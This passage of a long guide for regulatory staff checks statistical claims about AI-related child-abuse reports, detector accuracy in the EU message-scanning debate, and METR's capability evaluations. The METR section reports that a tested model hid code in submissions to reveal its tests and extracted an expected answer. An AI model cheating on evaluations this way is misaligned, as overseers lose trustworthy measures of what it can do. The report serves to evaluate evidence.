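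NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made abuse material. This matches the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000, so about 80% of it seems to come from the 145,000 row. NCMEC describes that row inconsistently. The March post refers to people who "alter or manipulate" abuse files, but NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* refers to people who use AI "to engage or alter" a file. If "engage" includes uploading an existing photograph to a chatbot that then refuses to do anything with it, some of the 145,000 reports involve a serious crime but no new AI-generated image. The 182,000 may be right, but the question asked about the 485,000 applies to it too.

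Some critics then overcorrected. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, had told Bloomberg that apart from Amazon's, the year's AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn inferred that reports of AI-generated abuse material were very rare, and Techdirt repeated this. Two months later, NCMEC's breakdown showed hundreds of thousands of AI-related reports from other sources. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, since the same article says other companies had made "a handful" of those, although 12,000 is far more than a handful.

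NCMEC's labels also suggest that companies miss a lot of AI-generated material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had marked just over 11,000, about one for every 14 that staff identified. The 11,000 evidently excludes Amazon's million reports, probably because Amazon sent no files to mark. So the companies' ticks exaggerated the problem in some reports and understated it in others. The comparison is imperfect because companies could mark individual files only from October 2023, and NCMEC's staff can also misjudge whether an image is AI-generated. But staff would have to misjudge a large share of the files to explain a difference this big.

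The upward trend also appears to hold without Amazon's reports. Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them were among that year's 67,000, everyone else filed about 36,000, and the comparable figure for 2025 is roughly ten times as high. Some of the increase may come from companies searching more thoroughly.

The IWF's counts avoid the checkbox problem. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* records 449,298 abuse images in 2025, of which 4,586, or 1%, were AI-generated. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The two totals for 2025 differ by 74, too few to affect the comparison. Finding 40% more images in half the time is strong evidence that the number the IWF finds is growing, though that number also depends on where it looks.

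NCMEC's figures are easier to interpret as shares of the 21.3 million reports the CyberTipline received in 2025. The 1.5 million reports connected with AI would be 7% of the total, but the share falls to about 2% when Amazon's reports are removed from both numbers. The 182,000 would be about 0.9%. These shares help an agency decide how to divide its staff between AI cases and others. But a small share of so many reports can still involve many children. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims of AI-generated material identified since 2023.

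An entry in the register could therefore read: "In 2025, NCMEC received roughly 330,000 to 400,000 reports with some connection to generative AI, not counting about 1.1 million from Amazon, nearly all of which Amazon retracted. Up to about 182,000 concerned making, altering or possessing AI-generated abuse material." This entry is much less likely than "485,000" to mislead whoever drafts the rule.

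### Jumps that come from the reporting

NCMEC's statistics show how much a count can change when only the reporting changes. Online companies filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the REPORT Act, which Congress passed between those years and which made such reports compulsory. Changes in reporting can also lower a total. Souras, testifying for NCMEC, told Congress that the number of reported incidents had dropped by seven million in 2024. This was partly because Meta had stopped reporting some images that broke its own rules but did not meet the legal definition of child pornography. She warned that the drop did not mean fewer crimes.

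The AI series has the same weakness at its starting point. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January 2023 but didn't give companies a checkbox to flag AI-generated files until that October, so the 4,700 may be too low. Dividing a later total by 4,700 therefore gives a very large multiple that partly reflects the addition of the checkbox.

The 2026 total may mislead in the other direction. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon now has people check what its scanner finds on the public web before reporting it. If that removes most of the false alarms, AI-related reports could fall by about a million from the published 2025 total, and someone will probably claim that the problem is shrinking. Officials can prevent this misreading by noting the reporting changes they know about next to any number they use.

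In June 2026 Senator Ossoff (2026) sent NCMEC a set of questions that a regulator could reuse with few changes. He asked it to define a "generative AI nexus" and to give the number of reports for each year since 2023, with companies' reports separate from the public's. He also asked which companies had filed reports, how many reports involved a chatbot conversation, and how many involved AI-generated images. For his state, Georgia, he asked how many reports NCMEC had judged actionable. If someone had asked these questions in July 2025, the answers, or NCMEC's inability to give them, would have exposed the problem six months earlier.

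### A forecast and a withdrawn paper

*Facing Reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the EU's police agency, stated that, according to experts, as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026. The estimate, a prediction rather than a measurement, appears to come from a 2020 book on deepfakes by the commentator Nina Schick. People have often quoted it as Europol's own forecast, leaving out the "as much as" and the "may".

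The forecast fails at the second step, because "online content" could mean web pages, hours of video or everything anyone uploads, and "synthetically generated" might or might not include a photograph retouched with AI. Even in December 2026, nobody can say whether the forecast came true. It reached an official document, since Europol is a public body, but the report is research and is not binding. It is unclear whether any rule has relied on the forecast.

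The second case is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan, a business school, and Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. It examined about 2,800 incidents and attributed to AI about 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. But the 80% was the share of attacks by groups that the researchers believed used AI. A gang that once used a chatbot to translate an email could have all its attacks counted, including those that did not involve AI.

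The security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicly attacked the paper that autumn, and MIT took it down, saying it was being updated. No rule is known to have relied on the 80% figure, and it is unclear whether any official document repeated it. News articles that cite a withdrawn paper usually stay online, so staff should open the original on the day they cite it and check it again before the rule is published.

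## Checking a claim that a detector works

Staff need to know a detector's precision, which is the share of its alarms that will be right once a school or a messaging company uses it. They can't get this from an accuracy figure, even one they have traced to a real test. Precision depends on the detector's recall (the share of targets, such as AI-written essays, that it flags), its false positive rate (the share of everything else that it flags) and the base rate (how common targets are).

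Suppose a detector examines *N* items and the base rate is *b*. Then *Nb* of the items are targets, and a detector with recall *r* flags *rNb* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) items are harmless, and with a false positive rate of *f* it flags *fN*(1 − *b*) of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels *N* and gives the formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

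If a school has 1,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them, a detector with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 90 of the AI essays and 18 of the pupils' own, so its precision is 83%. If AI wrote only 10 of the essays, the same detector flags 9 of those and about 20 of the pupils' own, and its precision falls to 31%. A vendor therefore can't promise a precision without knowing where the customer will use the product.

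"Accuracy" usually means the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. When the target is rare, a useless detector can still have high accuracy. In the school with 10 AI essays, a program that called every essay human would be 99% accurate but would catch none of the AI ones. Vendors and officials also use "accuracy" to mean recall or precision, so staff should ask which measure a figure refers to.

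Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the detector miss more targets. Recall and the false positive rate have to be measured at the same threshold. Otherwise, a vendor could quote the recall from a lenient setting and the false positive rate from a strict one.

The size of a test limits how low a false positive rate it can support. If a detector makes no false alarms on *n* independent harmless items, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*. A clean result on 3,000 items therefore supports a rate below about 0.1%, which may be enough for a school but is far too high for a service that scans a billion messages a day.

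### The Workado case

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. It told customers that it had developed the product on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), customers mostly submitted marketing text, and the detector was around 53% accurate when tested on non-academic text.

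The head of the agency's consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That may be unfair. The press release gives the 53% as accuracy on general-purpose content, which suggests a mixture of human and AI writing. But the agency's legal analysis refers to correctly classifying "AI-generated text", and if the testers used only AI-generated text, the 53% is recall, the share of AI text that the detector caught. A coin toss would also flag half of the human writing, and neither document gives the detector's false positive rate. If one text in ten is AI-written, a detector with 53% recall and a 1% false positive rate is right about 85% of the time when it flags a text. With a 50% false positive rate, it is right about 11% of the time.

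The advertised figure is too high on either reading. Even if the detector caught 53% of AI texts and never flagged a human one, its accuracy on an equal mix of AI and human texts would be only about 77%.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC voted 3–0 to finalize the order in August 2025, after receiving two comments. Under the order, the company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and post a description of it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The order covers detectors of AI-generated text, images and video, and runs for 20 years with some exceptions.

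The word "timeliness" matters because a detector's results on last year's AI models may be a poor guide to how it performs on this year's. But the order doesn't specify which measures Workado must report or require an independent tester. It also binds only one company, and it came after customers had already paid. A regulator who meets a similar claim in a docket can ask at the start what kind of text the developer used to train and test the detector. An honest answer from Workado would have revealed the problem before anyone ran a test.

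### New generators, edited text and different writers

Detectors often do worse on material unlike their training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, released in 2025, tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Scores were lower than on older benchmarks by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors and models retrained on the new material did better, but the commercial detectors still fell short of human forensic analysts.

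Some detectors of AI text are much better than Workado's. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on text of several genres and lengths, written by people and by various AI models. One of them, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates near zero, even on passages under 50 words and on text that another program had rewritten to seem human. It was the only one of the four that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

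So a submitter who tells a regulator that nobody can detect AI writing is also wrong, or at least was in 2025. But even a false positive rate of 0.5% can be too high. If one essay in a hundred is AI-written and the detector catches nearly all of those, about a third of the essays it flags will be human-written.

A detector can also do well on average but work badly for a particular group. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors called 61% of them AI-generated, though they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the test essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

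Those detectors are now old, and newer ones may not have the same fault. Staff still need the false positive rate for each group, because the overall rate can be low even when a small group receives most of the false flags. Suppose 5% of pupils write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of their essays and 1% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is about 2%, but about half of the wrongly flagged essays come from that 5% of pupils.

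People may also disagree about whether edited text counts as AI-written. If a pupil writes an essay and has a chatbot correct the grammar, one school will call the result cheating and another won't. A vendor who counts such essays as human will report a different false positive rate from one who leaves them out of the test. The body has to decide which kinds of text a detector should flag before it can judge whether the detector flags them.

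The most useful data to request are four counts from one test at the threshold the customer will use: targets flagged, targets missed, harmless items flagged and harmless items passed. Staff can calculate all the measures from those counts and recalculate precision for whatever base rate they expect. They should also ask when the test took place, which AI systems produced the fakes, whether anyone edited those fakes, and who wrote the genuine items.

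### Vendor figures in the EU's message-scanning proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against online child sexual abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". The proposal would let a court or independent authority order a messaging or hosting service to search for known abuse images, new abuse images, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Services find known images by comparing hashes, the short codes Amazon used to scan its training data. New images aren't on any list of known hashes, so finding them requires a classifier, a program trained on examples to recognise abuse material. Finding grooming requires software that analyses conversations.

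The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal, included performance figures for these tools. The figure for new images came from Thorn, an American non-profit that builds detection software. According to *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, by the children's rights group CRIN, an operator could reportedly set Thorn's classifier to 99.9% precision and still find 80% of the abuse material in the test data. The Commission attributed this result to "data from bench tests", which appear to have been Thorn's own. CRIN found no independent verification.

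Thorn had an interest in the outcome. Its *Protecting Children from Sexual Abuse* (September 2022) called the proposal "groundbreaking". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) noted that a committee of the Parliament had later asked it to map which companies took part in preparing the proposal, with special attention to Thorn. An interested party can still report a true number, but Thorn's interest was a reason to arrange an outside check. Another reason was that few organisations may lawfully hold the images such a test needs.

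For grooming, the Commission cited a Microsoft figure of 88% accuracy for a tool developed under the name Project Artemis. But in a September 2022 position paper, quoted by CRIN, Microsoft recommended against "reliance on this figure when discussing EU policy", because it concerned one English-language technique trained on a small set of known grooming cases. The EU has 24 official languages, and groomers and children use slang in all of them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Complementary impact assessment* (2023) treats the 88% as sensitivity, another word for recall. If so, the figure doesn't show how many innocent conversations the tool would flag. The study still repeats the 88% in its main text and puts Microsoft's warning in a footnote.

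The best-known figure for detecting known images is a false positive rate of 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hashing tool. Parliament's researchers traced it to written testimony that Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped to develop PhotoDNA, gave to a US congressional committee in 2019. They called the rate "claimed" and found no independent review of the tool. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a report on voluntary scanning, cites only the same testimony but describes the rate more firmly, as "estimated, on the basis of testing".

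Staff should ask whether the figure is a rate per image or per comparison between two images. Parliament's study treats it as one false match per 50 billion images. If it was originally calculated per comparison, the rate per image would be much higher, because a service compares each image with a whole list of hashes. With a million hashes on the list, it would be about 1 in 50,000. Directly testing a rate of 1 in 50 billion images would, by the 3/*n* rule, require running about 150 billion harmless images through the tool without a false match. The figure may well come from a statistical model instead, which could be sound, but a reviewer would need to see it.

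The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed a draft of the impact assessment before the proposal came out. Its second opinion was "positive with reservations" (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2022). The board was not required to repeat Thorn's or Microsoft's tests.

### A billion messages a day

Parliament's study applied Thorn's figures to an imaginary service that carries one billion messages a day, 10,000 of them containing abuse material. With 80% recall, the classifier finds 8,000 of the 10,000 and misses 2,000. The study assumed a false positive rate of 0.1%, which gives about a million false alarms among the innocent messages. About 1,008,000 messages are therefore flagged, and 8,000 of them contain abuse material, a precision of roughly 0.8%.

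This conflicts with the 99.9% precision that Thorn reported. At that precision, 8,000 correct alarms a day would come with only about 8 false ones. The expected number of false alarms differs by a factor of about 125,000 between the two readings of Thorn's claim.

The discrepancy comes from the 0.1%, which the study assumed rather than measured. The study sets the "accuracy (sensitivity and specificity)" of Thorn's tool to 99.9%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that a detector correctly passes, so a specificity of 99.9% means a false positive rate of 0.1%. But Thorn's figure was for precision. It can't have been for sensitivity either, because sensitivity is recall, the share of abuse material found, and the same sentence puts that at 80%. Double-blind external peer review did not correct the mistake.

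The Commission's 2025 report makes a similar mistake in the other direction. It states that Thorn's classifier can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". A precision of 99% means that 1% of flagged images are harmless. Calculating the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless images that get flagged, also requires the recall and the base rate. The Commission's source was a Thorn announcement from May 2021. By November 2025 a better test should have been available, or the Commission could have said that there wasn't one.

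Parliament's assumption might still be close to the truth. Precision depends on the mixture of items in the test, so we can rearrange the formula to find the false positive rate that would produce 99.9% precision at 80% recall for different mixtures. The table shows each rate and the result of applying it to the billion messages.

| Abuse material as a share of the test data | Implied false positive rate | False alarms per billion messages | Precision on those messages |
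|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08% | about 800,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.009% | about 89,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.0008% | about 8,100 | 50% |
| 0.001%, as in Parliament's example | 0.0000008% | about 8 | 99.9% |

If half of Thorn's test images were abuse material, which would be a natural way to build a bench test, the implied false-alarm rate is 0.08% and Parliament's figure of a million false alarms is about right. The rate in the last row is much harder to believe as a bench result, because to demonstrate it testers would have to run the detector on about 375 million harmless images without a single false alarm. Knowing the composition of the test set would have narrowed the dispute a lot, and it would have been easy to ask for.

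The imaginary service is also a flawed example. An image classifier doesn't examine text-only messages, so if one message in ten carries an image, the false alarms drop to about 100,000 and the precision rises to 7%. The assumed base rate may be too high, which would lower the precision again. Microsoft told the Commission that it had processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or 0.00027%. That is roughly a quarter of the rate in Parliament's example, though it leaves out whatever Microsoft missed. No plausible adjustment makes a 0.1% false-alarm rate acceptable for scanning everybody's images, unless people or other software can easily remove the false alarms afterwards.

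CRIN quotes an estimate that reviewing a million false alarms would occupy 400 people, or about 800 once holidays, weekends and training are included, if each reviewer needs ten seconds per item and gets through 2,500 a day. The estimate treats this as infeasible. A very large company could perhaps hire that many people, but a European agency checking alarms from dozens of services would struggle. Grooming detection would produce far more false alarms. Some experts think it is hard to get error rates much below 5% to 10% from text alone, and CRIN calculates that this would mean 50 to 100 million false alarms per billion messages.

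### Error rates from companies already scanning

Some companies have scanned messages voluntarily for years under a temporary exception to EU privacy law. The exception requires them to report their errors, but each company calculated something different, so the Commission's 2025 report could not replace bench tests with results from real use.

| Company | Error ratio, 2023 | Error ratio, 2024 | How the company calculated it |
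|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm, divided by all hash matches |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored and actions reversed after appeals, divided by all items it acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed, divided by appeals (zero divided by zero) |
| Microsoft | None | None | It told the Commission that it had too little data |
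| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action, divided by flagged cases |

None of these ratios is a false positive rate as defined above, although the report's heading labels them "false positives". Calculating that rate requires the number of harmless items scanned, which only Microsoft and LinkedIn came close to giving. None of the companies reported recall.

Google's ratio is the share of its alarms that were false, so its precision in 2023 was about 98.9%. That estimate is based on only 1,576 flagged items, 18 of which reviewers rejected. At PhotoDNA's stated rate of 1 in 50 billion, Google would have had to scan 900 billion images to get 18 false matches from chance resemblance. It is more likely that some of the errors arose because a hash list contained an image that Google's reviewers did not consider abuse material. Google also uses tools other than PhotoDNA,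 so its errors don't disprove the PhotoDNA figure, but they suggest that the figure leaves out some of the ways a person can be wrongly flagged.

Meta's ratio looks the lowest, apart from LinkedIn's meaningless zero, but it counts only errors that users appealed and Meta then admitted. In 2023 users appealed the removal of about 254,500 items, and Meta restored about 11,600 (4.6%) of them. The ratio leaves out anyone who wrongly lost an account and gave up. The true share of errors might be close to Meta's ratio or several times higher.

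Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, has the worst ratio, but it may be the most informative. Its figures cover new images and grooming, for which there is little other evidence. Judging by these figures, moderators acted on 80% of flagged cases in 2023 and 87% in 2024, far above the 0.8% in Parliament's example. This may be because Yubo has a much higher base rate than an ordinary messaging service, or because it sets a strict threshold and misses many cases. Yubo's own moderators also judged the cases. Still, the result is evidence that such a detector can be useful on some services, and it would be worth having an outsider repeat the measurement.

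The Commission calls Yubo's 87% an "accuracy rate", although it is a precision. It then mentions research in which software for detecting grooming reached 92% accuracy, meaning it classified 92% of all conversations correctly. The two percentages measure different things, and at a low base rate a tool with 92% accuracy could have a precision close to zero. Because the Commission uses the same word for both, a reader would naturally but mistakenly conclude from them that the research tool did slightly better than Yubo's.

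The Commission had tried to prevent this by adopting a standard reporting form in November 2024, but the companies did not use it, arguing that it came near the end of the reporting period. Member states' data were patchy too. For example, Germany's count of 19,344 identified child victims in 2024 may include cases with no connection to the internet.

The Commission had to assess in its report whether voluntary scanning was proportionate, which in EU law means roughly whether its benefits justify its interference with people's rights. It wrote that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", but concluded that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate" (the derogation is the exception that allows scanning). The absence of such indications is weak evidence of proportionality when nobody has collected comparable error rates. The Commission could have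 said that it did not know and still argued for continuing, because stopping might leave children in danger while better data were collected. That argument would have rested on a judgement about which mistake is worse, and readers could have openly disagreed with it.

### The case for scanning

Supporters of the proposal responded to the arithmetic. The European Commission (2023) emphasised that a service would scan only after an order, that the scanning would be targeted and temporary, and that hashing flags an image only when it matches known abuse material. Child Safety in Europe's *Myth Busting & Facts on the Proposed Regulation on Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) adds that companies can set very strict thresholds for classifiers and have trained analysts check every alarm. An EU centre would then filter the reports before they reached the police.

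The distinction between hashing and classifiers is sound. Parliament's study found that detection of known material is relatively accurate, and that detection of new material and grooming is substantially less accurate. Hashing can still fail. The study notes that people can alter images to escape a match or cause a false one, and Amazon's loose setting produced about a million false alarms on web data. But a service that uses strict matching against a well-kept list doesn't face anything like the problem in the billion-message example.

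Adjustable thresholds are a weaker answer, because using them to reduce false alarms also lowers recall, and a regulator needs to know by how much. Child Safety in Europe states that companies in practice tune their tools for extremely high precision. Amazon did the opposite, at least on its training data. A vendor could settle the point by publishing recall and the false positive rate on realistic material at a range of thresholds.

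Human review only partly protects people from being reported to the police by mistake. Suppose reviewers receive the million false alarms and 8,000 true ones, and classify 99% of them correctly. They wrongly confirm about 10,000 innocent messages and rightly confirm 7,920, so more than half of what they pass on is still false. If a different team with the same skill checks those items again, the precision rises to about 99%. That assumes the two teams' mistakes are independent, which may not be true for the hardest images. Parliament's study predicts very high error rates where the person shown is close to the age of consent, and two reviewers could easily misjudge the same photograph.

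Child Safety in Europe also compares the tools to speed cameras, which society accepts despite some false positives because they save lives. But the base rates are very different. If one driver in ten is speeding, 99% of the drivers flagged by a camera with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate are speeding. The same error rates applied to abuse images in private messages gave a precision of 0.8%. Targeting improves precision by raising the base rate. If investigators scanned only a group of accounts in which one message in a hundred was illegal, the same software would have a precision of 89%.

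A precision of 0.8%, or about 125 false alarms for every true one, doesn't by itself settle whether to scan, either. By the earlier rule for weighing mistakes, having a person look at the alarms is worthwhile if missing a real case is more than 125 times as harmful as letting a stranger view one innocent private message. Many people would think it is, particularly if a child is still being abused. They might reasonably want a much higher precision before the police searched anyone's home. The calculation leaves out harms that don't depend on false alarms, such as people writing less freely because software reads their messages.

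The best argument for classifiers is that hashing can't find an image that nobody has seen before. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* points out that new material has to be discovered before it can go on a list, and that AI now generates images that are always new. A law that allowed only hashing would miss those images until they were found some other way. In *Study 'risks decades of progress' in fight against child sexual abuse online*, IWF had also complained that the researchers behind Parliament's study had not consulted widely enough and had missed its expertise. More consultation might well have caught the misreading of Thorn's figure, but it would not have supplied an independent test.

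Parliament's study concluded that compulsory detection of new material and grooming would likely fail the proportionality test. It based this on the million false alarms, case law against general monitoring, interviews with experts who expected high error rates, and the limited capacity of the police to deal with more reports. The conclusion could therefore still hold if the 0.1% were corrected, although the figure of a million false alarms would need a caveat.

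### Where the law stands in December 2026

The EU has not adopted the permanent regulation. The temporary exception lapsed on 3 April 2026 because lawmakers had not agreed on an extension. They restored it on 31 July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. It allows but does not require companies to scan, and it covers classifiers and grooming detection as well as hashing. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) notes that it excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

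Negotiators still disagree about where the evidence about detectors becomes weak. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable from November, at least nine governments want to let companies voluntarily search for known images, new images and grooming. Some other governments would allow searches for known and new images, and some only for known ones. Parliament, according to the cable, wants searches only for known material, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Its position is close to what its 2023 study would support, though that doesn't prove the study caused it.

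Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reported that a sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on scanning private chats. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next round, on 8 December, is supposed to be the last. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, considered it far from certain that the negotiators would finish then. They had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, but even that is in doubt. Germany's bar association warned that the Irish presidency, which leads the talks for the governments, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning.

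Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the proposal. Critics have also cited the Commission's 2025 report. A representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft, for example, pointed to its lack of a clear answer on proportionality.

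More than four years after the proposal, the negotiators still have no independent measurement of how often a classifier would wrongly flag ordinary European users' messages. The regulation could help produce one by requiring companies to report the four counts separately for each technology, at the threshold in use. From the first day, companies could count the flagged items that reviewers rejected. To estimate the missed targets, they would need people to check a sample of unflagged items, which raises its own privacy problems.

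## Checking a claim about what a model can do or how dangerous it is

Testers can score a detector on items whose origin they already know. They have no similar set of known answers for checking a claim that a general-purpose model "can do a programmer's work" or "could help someone make a weapon", because the result depends on the task and on how people use the model. Staff can still find out exactly what someone tested and ask how far the result applies to the situation the rule covers.

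### Questions to ask about a capability claim

Staff should put these questions to the submitter in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. Which version of the model did the testers use? One product name can cover several. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. A result from the second version shows what the model can do, but an ordinary customer may be unable to get the same result.
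2. Which tasks did the model attempt? "Coding" could mean completing a single line or rebuilding a whole product. Staff should read some of the tasks and see how the testers decided whether an answer was right.
3. Could the answers have been in the training data? A model that has seen a question may simply remember the solution. Testers can keep their tasks private, or compare scores on tasks published before and after the developer collected the data. A large drop on the newer tasks suggests memory, unless those tasks are also harder.
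4. How much effort went into getting the best performance? Models usually need a scaffold, software that gives them tools and manages their steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes adjusting the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before running the main test on different ones. A tester who skips this may underestimate the model, and one who adjusts it on the test itself may overestimate it.
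5. How many runs were there, and which ones counted? METR runs each task six times. Staff should ask for all the runs, including any that the testers threw out.
6. Compared with whom? A model may beat a student but lose to a specialist, or beat a specialist who had an hour and no access to earlier work on the problem.

The answer to the fifth question can determine the whole result. METR (2026) reported in its June summary on GPT-5.6 Sol that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and extracted source code containing an expected answer. Counting those runs as successes would credit the model with solving problems it had avoided, while counting them as failures could hide an ability to solve the same problems without cheating.

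Time also limits what testers can learn. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, used five tasks, and called the evaluation preliminary. Evaluators with longer access inside a company can do more.

### What METR's time horizons measure

Probably the best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do each of its tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is

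*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A submitter who cites the 27-hour figure could easily claim too much.

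The first limit is that the 50% horizon isn't a reliable guide for an agency that needs a system to work nearly every time. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The true β may differ, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

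The 27 hours measures how long the task takes people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might need far less than 27 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) rounds 27 hours, about three and a half working days, up to a week, and its headline leaves out that the model fails such tasks half the time.

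Most of METR's tasks involve software and have success criteria that a computer can check. The November update added some that need more judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR's own researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. They rated work by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below" it. So the models are improving at these tasks too, but a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't show that a model can choose a good research question.

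### How uncertain the 27 hours is

The November result of 27 hours is uncertain partly because most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, according to Faisal. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the November result, the horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

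The number of long tasks also matters. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range the leading models were in during 2025. If a model succeeded at 7 of 14 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 23% to 77%. METR's estimates were more precise than that because its curve also draws on shorter and longer tasks. The topics were also public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to affect the result.

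By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 13 months. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. November's 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although it comes from different tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help it measure the best models.

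The third problem is that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check whether tasks get steadily harder for AI the longer they take humans. He found little increase in difficulty between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

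The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the horizons equally cancels out when we compare them. The trend could change if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, but he could not test this. The doubling time also depends on the period, so anyone who quotes one should say which years it covers. In January, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of seven months for a trend that began with GPT-2, a 2019 model.

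Results from inside companies suggest that models' time horizons are much shorter on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their models could complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. But Naam converted scores on another index into time horizons to get those estimates, and some of the tasks that employees give a model may be impossible. Both problems could exaggerate the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because METR also found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result.

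A regulator could safely write that in November 2026 the best public models succeeded about half the time on self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer very roughly 27 hours. A submitter who uses METR's work to argue that AI can replace a profession needs evidence from that profession.

### Why a failed test does not prove inability

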